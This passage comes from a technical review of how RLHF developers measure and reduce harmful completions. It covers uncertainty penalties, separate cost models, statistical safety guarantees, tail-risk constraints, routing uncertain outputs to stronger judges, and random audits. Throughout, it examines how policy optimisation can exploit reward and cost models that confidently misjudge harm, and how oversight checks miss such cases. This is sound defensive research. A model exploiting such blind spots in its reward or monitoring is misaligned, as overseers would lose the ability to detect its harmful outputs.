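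If a study reports harm rates for only the two optimised policies, readers can't tell whether pessimism prevented new harm or removed harm already present in the reference policy, so the study also needs to report the reference policy's harm rate. The same distinction applies to best-of-n, which can return a harmful completion only if one of its n draws is harmful. Its harm rate is therefore at most n times the reference policy's. For example, if 1 draw in 10,000 is harmful, at most 0.64% of the selected completions can be harmful when n is 64.

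Disagreement between reward models may be a better signal for unfamiliar harms than for familiar ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested two reward models trained on a gold model's labels and differing only in random seed. On samples from a language model before reinforcement learning, their disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). On unfamiliar completions that the researchers generated to have high uncertainty, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that disagreement can help find adversarial examples, but that penalising it throughout training may mostly add noise.

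Part of this contrast is probably an artefact. Two scores give a very rough estimate of disagreement, which could hide a weak relation among ordinary samples. A wider range of uncertainty also tends to produce a larger correlation, and the gold score measures general quality rather than harm. Still, the result suggests that an uncertainty penalty will do little about harmful replies that the reference policy already writes in a familiar style. The KL penalty doesn't help with these either, because it pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. Reducing them requires a score that identifies them as harmful.

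### Which score to be pessimistic about

One way to get such a score is to measure harm separately from helpfulness. Pessimism has to count uncertainty against a completion, so a developer subtracts the uncertainty from a helpfulness or safety score, where higher is better, and adds it to a harm score, where higher is worse.

The rule for costs follows from treating a cost c as a reward of −c. Putting −c into the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues and reversing the sign again gives an effective cost of

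β log( average of exp(c/β) )

which for a normal distribution is the mean cost plus its variance divided by 2β. This is the same expression as the optimistic formula for rewards, but for costs it is the cautious one. Getting the sign wrong would be serious. A completion with a mean cost of −1 and a variance of 4 has a cautious cost of 1 when β is 1. Subtracting the uncertainty instead would give −3, so the completion would look safer the less the cost model knew about it.

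Separate scores could also prevent the adverse case above. The reward models' predictions of how helpful raters would find an unfamiliar refusal might be uncertain, while a cost model confidently predicts that the refusal is harmless. A penalty only on uncertainty about cost would then not penalise the refusals. It would reduce harmful replies only if the cost model's predictions were less certain for them than for the refusals.

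OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, has a separate safety score. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, the reward for a safety-related prompt is

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that severely violates the content policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering useful alternatives, so the language model has an incentive to give a safe partial answer.

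The reward as described has no uncertainty term, but the safety score is an obvious place to add one. Suppose a detailed chemistry answer has h = 0.9, and an ensemble gives it a mean safety score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A general answer has h = 0.6 and a safety score of 1 from every member. Multiplying h by mean safety gives the detailed answer the higher reward, 0.72 against 0.60. If the developer first subtracts one standard deviation from the safety score, the detailed answer's reward falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the general answer's stays at 0.60 because the ensemble members agree.

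Yuan and colleagues also measured harm more directly than most work on pessimism does. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four replies to each and recorded whether each reply was unsafe and how severe the harm was. In a separate test, human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with safe-completion training gave safe replies 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on refusals, and its share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower.

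On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking had moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the training method. The share of unsafe replies that are severe can also fall because a model produces more mild failures rather than fewer severe ones, so the comparison should use severe harms per reply. Even so, these improvements came from better scoring of harm, without any pessimism. Pessimism should therefore be judged by whether it improves on a policy that already has a good safety score.

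### A guarantee about average cost

*Safe RLHF* (2023) also separates the two scores, but uses the harm score as a constraint. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe, which set the boundary between the two at a cost of 0.

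A policy that meets the constraint on a sample of completions might fail it on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee against this with a two-step method called HC-RLHF.

1. Train the language model under a stricter constraint, mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ. K depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the chance of failure that the developer will accept.

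2. Test the trained model on m held-out prompts. Calculate an upper bound on its average cost, mean + t · (standard deviation)/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution. Accept the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise report that the method found no solution.

The experiments used δ = 0.1 and m = 4,000, so the margin in the second step is only 2% of the standard deviation. The first step is much stricter. If the batch size in its formula is 32, the number of completions each processor handled at once, then K is about 0.97 and training aims to keep the average cost nearly a full standard deviation below the threshold.

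Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with τ = 0 and 1,000 training prompts. All 30 models passed the test and met the constraint on a large held-out dataset. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, since a failure rate of 10% would produce 30 successes in a row only 4% of the time. They then tried five thresholds on a 3-billion-parameter model, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), but the comparison method did not meet −9 or −12.

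They also had GPT-4o mini compare the two methods' replies to 100 test prompts.

| Model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |

Both harmlessness results favour HC-RLHF, but neither is significant at the 5% level (a sign test gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10). They also only compare which reply was less harmful, so they don't measure how often either method produced a dangerous one. The trained cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies as safe, but HC-RLHF had optimised against that same cost model. Some of the advantage may come from the stricter constraint, in which case Safe RLHF with a lower threshold might do as well.

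HC-RLHF accounts for a different kind of uncertainty from the one an ensemble measures. Its bound allows for the chance that 4,000 completions have a lower average cost than the policy's output as a whole. This margin approaches zero as the number of completions grows, even if the cost model's scores for them are unreliable. The guarantee therefore leaves three gaps.

The test limits a policy's average cost, not individual harms. Suppose harmless replies have a cost of −5 and dangerous ones a cost of 20. A policy that gives dangerous replies 10% of the time has an average cost of −2.5, with an upper bound of −2.35, so it easily passes the test at τ = 0. The test would start to reject policies only when about 19% of replies were dangerous. The stricter training constraint would allow about 3%.

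It also assumes the cost model's scores are correct. If the cost model gives a dangerous reply a cost of −5, that reply counts as evidence of safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples of the opposite mistake, in which the Safe RLHF cost model gave safe replies scores of 0.80 and 0.70, in the unsafe range. The paper attributes these errors to the comparisons, which force the model to assign a higher cost to one of two harmless replies, and to the model's tendency to react to certain words regardless of context. Such a model could also miss harm expressed without those words. HC-RLHF also drops the safe and unsafe labels and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. As with a reward model, adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, so nothing in the training makes 0 the boundary between safe and unsafe.

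The proof also assumes that the sample's average cost is normally distributed and that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. The first assumption is reasonable for common harms in a large sample. But if 1 completion in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 4,000 contains none, in which case neither the average nor the standard deviation will reflect the danger. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the prompts, such as users rephrasing requests to avoid detection, could weaken the guarantee.

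A developer could partly account for the cost model's errors by adding an ensemble's uncertainty to each cost before running the test, though errors shared by every member would remain. To estimate an upper bound on the harm rate, the developer could label each of the 4,000 completions as harmful or not. If none were harmful and every label was right, the true rate would be below about 0.06% with 90% confidence.

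### Constraints on the worst outcomes

Some methods replace the average reward with a measure of the worst completions. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst fraction α of completions. In the example where 1 completion in 10,000 is worth −50 and the rest are worth 1, the worst 1% average 0.49 instead of the 1 they would average without the harm. This drop is about 100 times larger than the drop in the overall average. CVaR estimates are noisier, however, because they use fewer completions. The worst 0.1% of 4,000 completions is only four.

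Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole cost distributions. They want the new policy's cost to be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile: its median cost should be no higher, its 99th percentile should be no higher, and so on. Perfect dominance of this kind is hard to train for, so their method, RAD, instead requires the total improvement across quantiles to reach a target:

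∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and κ is the target. The paper reports that RAD produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails and performed better on HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful behaviour, while staying competitive on helpfulness.

As written, however, this constraint ignores any quantile at which the new policy is worse. If a new policy lowered the cost of 99.9% of completions by 1 and raised the cost of the worst 0.1% by 50, its total improvement would be 0.999, the same as if the worst completions had not changed. The average cost would at least reflect some of the damage. A developer concerned with rare harms would need the weighted version that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also offer, which can put most of the weight on the highest costs so that a policy can't reach the target without improving there.

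Neither CVaR nor RAD accounts for harm that the cost model misses. If the cost model gives a dangerous reply a low cost, the reply ranks among the best completions, so a measure of the worst ones excludes it. Adding uncertainty to the cost could move the reply toward the worst end, but only if the cost model's uncertainty about that reply is high.

### Existing comparisons of harm

No published study, including that of Coste and colleagues, appears to have counted harmful completions from two language models that differ only in a penalty on epistemic uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* names safety-constrained alignment as an application for future work.

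The nearest comparison is *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024), which penalises aleatoric uncertainty. Dorka trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the distribution of ratings a response might get for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network combines these distributions into one distribution of rewards. Dorka then trained a language model on the average of −exp(−a·r) over that distribution, where r is the reward and a larger a gives more weight to low rewards. This average ranks completions exactly as the joint formula of Hahami and colleagues does when β = 1/a.

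The resulting language model gave fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on an ordinary single score. That is encouraging, but the reward combines several qualities, so an extremely negative response need not be harmful. The two language models were also trained with different reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty applies to responses on which raters would disagree, so it does nothing about a harmful response that nearly all raters like.

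| Work | What the method adds | Evidence about harm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorka | Caution about varied ratings | Fewer extremely negative responses | Epistemic uncertainty, and a count of harms |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF | A margin for sampling error | 46 wins to 29 and 49 to 33 on harmlessness | Errors in the cost model |
| Chittepu and colleagues, RAD | A constraint on the cost distribution | Less harm than Safe RLHF on two benchmarks | Errors in the cost model |
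| Yuan and colleagues | A separate safety score | A third fewer clearly unsafe replies | Any effect of uncertainty |

These results show that developers can reduce harm by changing how they score or constrain it. It is still an open question whether penalizing reward-model uncertainty would reduce harm further.

### How many completions a test needs

To compare harm rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true difference), a researcher needs about

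n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

completions from each policy. The table includes the adverse and favourable cases from the earlier example.

| Harm rate without penalty | Harm rate with penalty | Completions per policy | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.039% (favourable) | 29,000 | 29 and 11 |
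| 0.1% | 0.144% (adverse) | 98,000 | 98 and 141 |

Detecting that a penalty has halved a harm rate takes enough samples for the unpenalised policy to produce about 47 harms, however rare the harm is. A safety benchmark with a few hundred prompts could easily fail to detect that a penalty had halved a harm rate of 0.1%, or raised it by 44%.

These figures assume that every label is correct. Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of harmful completions but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Most of its flags will be false alarms, and the number of completions needed to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% rises from 47,000 to about 440,000. If people check every flagged completion and remove the false alarms, about 52,000 completions per policy are enough, of which people need to read only around 300. The judge should not share training data with the reward models, or it may miss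 the same harms they do.

Repeated samples from one prompt give less information than samples from different prompts, because some prompts produce harm far more often than others. If harm labels for completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 36,000 completions, four for each of 9,000 prompts, give about as much information as 14,400 independent ones. The test needs far fewer completions if it uses prompts that often produce harm. About 430 per policy can distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of 5%. But safe replies to those prompts may be mostly refusals, so the penalty could have a different effect there than on ordinary prompts.

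A large sample of completions also can't make up for training each policy only once. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, some runs of the same method improved on the reference policy and others did not. Comparing several runs with the penalty to several without it would show whether a difference in harm comes from the penalty or from chance variation in training.

The choice of policies to compare matters as much as the sample size. The unpenalised policy should use the mean of the same ensemble, since averaging alone reduces some errors. Researchers could also train an unpenalised policy with a larger β, chosen so that it ends up as close to the reference policy as the penalised one. If it produces equally few harms, the penalty may be working only by limiting how far the language model moves. Another test is to shuffle the uncertainty values among the completions of each prompt before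 subtracting them. The penalties would then have the same sizes but no connection to the completions they apply to, so any extra reduction in harm from the real values would come from the information in the uncertainty estimates. Researchers also need to measure each policy's helpfulness and needless refusals, because a language model that refuses every request would produce no harmful completions.

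## Sending uncertain completions to a second check

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward of every uncertain completion, including the good ones. A developer can instead use uncertainty to flag completions that shouldn't be judged by the reward model alone, then drop them, have a stronger model judge them, or send them to people for labelling. A good completion that passes the second check keeps its full reward.

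A second check can remove a harmful completion only if the completion is flagged as uncertain and the check then recognises the harm. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100,000 high-scoring completions, the 2,000 flagged as uncertain included ten of the 30 harmful ones. A second judge that recognises 90% of harmful completions would find nine of those ten, and even a perfect judge would find only a third of the 30. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of harmless completions, the developer would lose about 100 of the 1,990 harmless completions flagged, instead of losing them all by rejecting everything flagged.

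### Dropping uncertain completions

Dropping uncertain completions takes the least work because it needs no second judge. Lou and colleagues tested this in 2024 with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the language model wrote several replies to each of 8,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them to form preference pairs, and the researchers trained only on the less uncertain half of the pairs. The resulting language model did better than one trained with the reward model recommended for that starting point, whereas training without the filter could make the language model degenerate.

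Another experiment added a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning for replies whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained model beat the starting model in 60.2% of comparisons. All three thresholds tested raised this win rate, and the loosest raised it most, probably because the stricter ones left too few usable replies.

These training runs appear to use the variance that a single reward model predicts for its ratings, not ensemble disagreement. This variance doesn't necessarily rise on unfamiliar text, but it did rise on the arithmetic problems the researchers used to stand in for unfamiliar data. The researchers compared filtering with no filtering, so the results don't show how much better it was to drop the uncertain half than a random half.

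Dropping uncertain pairs can also discard useful training data. If the preference data contain few refusals, pairs that compare a refusal with a dangerous answer may be among the most uncertain. The filter would remove them even where the reward model correctly preferred the refusal, leaving the language model fewer examples from which to learn to refuse.

A coarser filter removes whole topics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models in stages, leaves mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF stage because later stages can check those answers by rule or by running the code. In early experiments, including maths prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the score on AIME25, a competition mathematics test, by 2%.

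### Choosing what to send

If the second check can handle only a fixed number of completions, the developer can rank them by uncertainty and send the most uncertain ones. For example, if a training batch produces 1,536 comparisons and the judge can handle 150, the developer sets the threshold so that the most uncertain 9.8% exceed it.

The developer needs to reset this threshold during training, because uncertainty tends to rise as the language model moves away from text familiar to the reward model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* suggests adjusting it continually to stay within the judge's request limit. Recording the threshold is useful because, if it keeps rising, the developer is accepting completions that would have gone to the judge earlier in training.

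Small ensembles estimate variance too roughly for any threshold to be reliable. With five members whose scores are normally distributed, a completion whose true variance is twice the threshold will have an estimated variance below the threshold 26% of the time.

The number of cases that need a second check varies with the questions, so it can't be inferred from a budget. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. The cascade accepts JEV's verdict when JEV gives it a high probability and sends the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 held-out preference pairs, it sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder questions, it had to send 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy.

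About 100 labelled cases from a new source were enough to set the threshold, as long as the researchers used a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead of the best estimate. This cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. A hundred cases aren't enough for a harm that occurs once in thousands of completions, because the sample would probably contain no examples of it.

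Some methods offer formal guarantees. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) passes cases up a chain of judges and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to choosing among several replies. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual questions. An uncertain judge looks up evidence, and if the case stays uncertain, it goes to a person. But these guarantees limit only the average error rate. If a developer accepts 98,000 completions with an error rate of at most 1%, up to 980 verdicts can be wrong, and these could include all 20 unflagged harms in the earlier example.

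### A strong judge for uncertain pairs

Xu, Lu and colleagues, who proposed the adjustable threshold, ran the most direct test of referral from a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 preference pairs and sent its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Their reward model reads both completions at once and predicts the gap between their rewards, so there is no prompt offset to remove. The uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process). It passes the pair's embedding through 4,096 random cosine functions to get a new list of features φ, and then computes

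u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀH⁻¹φ)

Here H is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation on a linear head, computed with φ instead of the difference between embeddings. The cosines change how the estimate behaves far from the data. With a plain linear head, the standard deviation grows in proportion to a feature's size. Cosines are bounded, and two pairs have similar φ only if their embeddings are close, so u instead reflects distance from the training pairs. The method also limits how much the transformer's last layer can stretch its input, which helps keep those distances meaningful.

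The researchers use only u to decide which completions get a second check, and ignore how close the predicted preference is to 50%. A better judge may resolve a case that is unlike the reward model's training data, but it can't settle a question on which people's tastes differ.

They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse answer is often better presented.

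| Test and share sent | All pairs, random | All pairs, most uncertain | Safety pairs, random | Safety pairs, most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 87.5 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| RewardBench, 24.1% | 88.2 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 89.1 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0 | 68.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
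| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 70.0 | 71.6 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, 26.7% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 77.1 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Over all RewardBench pairs, selecting pairs for the judge by uncertainty improves accuracy more than selecting them at random. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% gave 86% of the improvement from sending every pair, while sending a random 42.5% gave 36%. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting by uncertainty is still more accurate for the same judging time. Judging the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and raised accuracy to 90.6%, while judging a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and raised it to 89.1%.

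The benefit was less certain when this method was used to train a language model. With uncertainty-based referral sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge, the model won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. It won 28.5% with random referral and 28.1% with no referral, and each figure has a margin of about two points. On AlpacaEval, uncertainty-based referral also scored slightly higher at every threshold. Neither benchmark measures how often the model gives harmful replies.

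### The result on safety prompts

On RewardBench's safety pairs, selecting by uncertainty did worse than random selection at the two larger budgets. The random result at the largest budget was partly luck, since it beat even the judge alone. Sending a random 42.5% of the safety pairs should give about 90.1% accuracy on average, and selecting by uncertainty gave 90.0%, so it seems to have been no better than random selection. On RM-Bench, selecting by uncertainty beat random selection by 0.7 to 1.3 points at the budgets in the table.

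At the largest RewardBench budget, referral cut errors on reasoning pairs from 10.0% to 3.0%, but on safety pairs only from 10.6% to 10.0%. The reward model may have been confident about the safety pairs it got wrong, so few of them reached the judge, DeepSeek-R1. The judge may also have repeated the mistakes, since it misranked 8.9% of the safety pairs by itself. The study reports the number of referrals only for the whole benchmark, so it is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributed.

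The question put to the judge also matters. DeepSeek-R1 compared replies overall on six criteria, only one of which was safety. A dangerous reply could win on helpfulness, correctness and detail, and if both replies were dangerous, one could still win. A developer looking for harm should ask the second judge whether each completion is harmful, separately from whether it is good.

### Returning the verdicts to training

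In Xu, Lu and colleagues' training runs, the language model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the signal for each reply was its average reward gap over the other three. For an uncertain pair, the judge's verdict immediately replaced the predicted gap with 2, 0 or −2. The reward model never changed, so it could make the same mistake in the next batch.

The researchers propose adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data, but they didn't test this. One verdict could then correct many later scores. Gleave and Irving found that labeling examples chosen by uncertainty did not reliably beat labeling randomly chosen ones. The new labels would at least cover the language model's current output, which the original preference data may not. Yes-or-no harm labels suit a cost model better than a reward model trained on comparisons. After any retraining, the developer has to recompute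 the uncertainties and set a new threshold.

Retraining also makes the second judge's mistakes persist. If the judge approves a harmful reply, the reward model learns to score similar replies highly and with less uncertainty, so later ones pass without a second check.

### Why the second judge has to differ

A judge's average accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy on referred cases, because these include the harmful completions that some of the reward models scored wrongly. For example, a judge that recognises 90% of harmful completions in general might recognise only four of the ten referred to it if it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

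A second judge may repeat the first judge's mistakes even if it is larger or comes from a different developer. Li and colleagues cite a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A stronger judge may also assign high confidence to a larger share of its wrong verdicts. GPT-6 gave at least 90% confidence to between 25% and 41% of its wrong preference verdicts, compared with 12% to 21% for JEV.

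The ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share, so the second check has to provide evidence of it. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models. Even with suitable checks, a guarantee takes a lot of data. The limit they derived on how far search can exploit an ensemble's errors was too loose to be informative with 80 pairs of maths answers, and a useful one would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

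An exact verifier compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against a set of tests. Its result doesn't depend on what raters like, so confident or flattering wording doesn't affect it. But it checks only what somebody specified. Code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw, and for most advice, no program can determine whether it is dangerous.

People can judge harms that no program can test for, but their labels add little if the developer asks the original raters the same question again. Asking a doctor whether a recommended dose is safe, for example, provides new information.

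*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge that takes few resources to run should be able to identify when it needs further guidance, and that its uncertainty should be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. To apply this to harmful outputs, a developer could train a model to predict when an expert would overturn the reward model's score. This prediction could flag a reply that every reward model confidently overrates, which disagreement between reward models would miss. However, the model would need to train on examples of confident mistakes, and developers won't collect these if they send only uncertain replies for a second check.

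### Auditing the confident completions

The developer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the completions that the uncertainty didn't flag. The earlier example has 98,000 of these. Suppose people check 1,000 of them and find no harm. If a fraction p were harmful, the chance of that result would be about (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% at p = 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit on the harmful fraction is about 0.3%, or nearly 300 completions.

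That limit is far above the 20 harmful completions left unflagged in the example. An audit of 1,000 unflagged completions has an 81% chance of finding none of them. Lowering the limit to 30 would take about 9,300 checks with no harmful completions found. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every harmful completion they check. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

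A small random audit is much better at detecting faults when optimisation has made them common, as it did with the list format in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. If a harmful habit appeared in just 1% of the unflagged completions, checking 1,000 of them would find about ten cases and would almost never miss the habit entirely. Repeating the audit during training would show whether the rate is rising.

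For rarer harms, the developer can sample more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged completions answer prompts about poisons, weapons or medicines, and 15 of the 20 missed harms are among them. Using 500 of the 1,000 checks on that group raises the chance of finding at least one harm from 19% to about 80%. The other 500 checks should cover the remaining completions, because a list of dangerous topics leaves out harms that nobody thought of. To estimate the overall rate of harm, the developer has to weight the results from the two groups by the groups' sizes.
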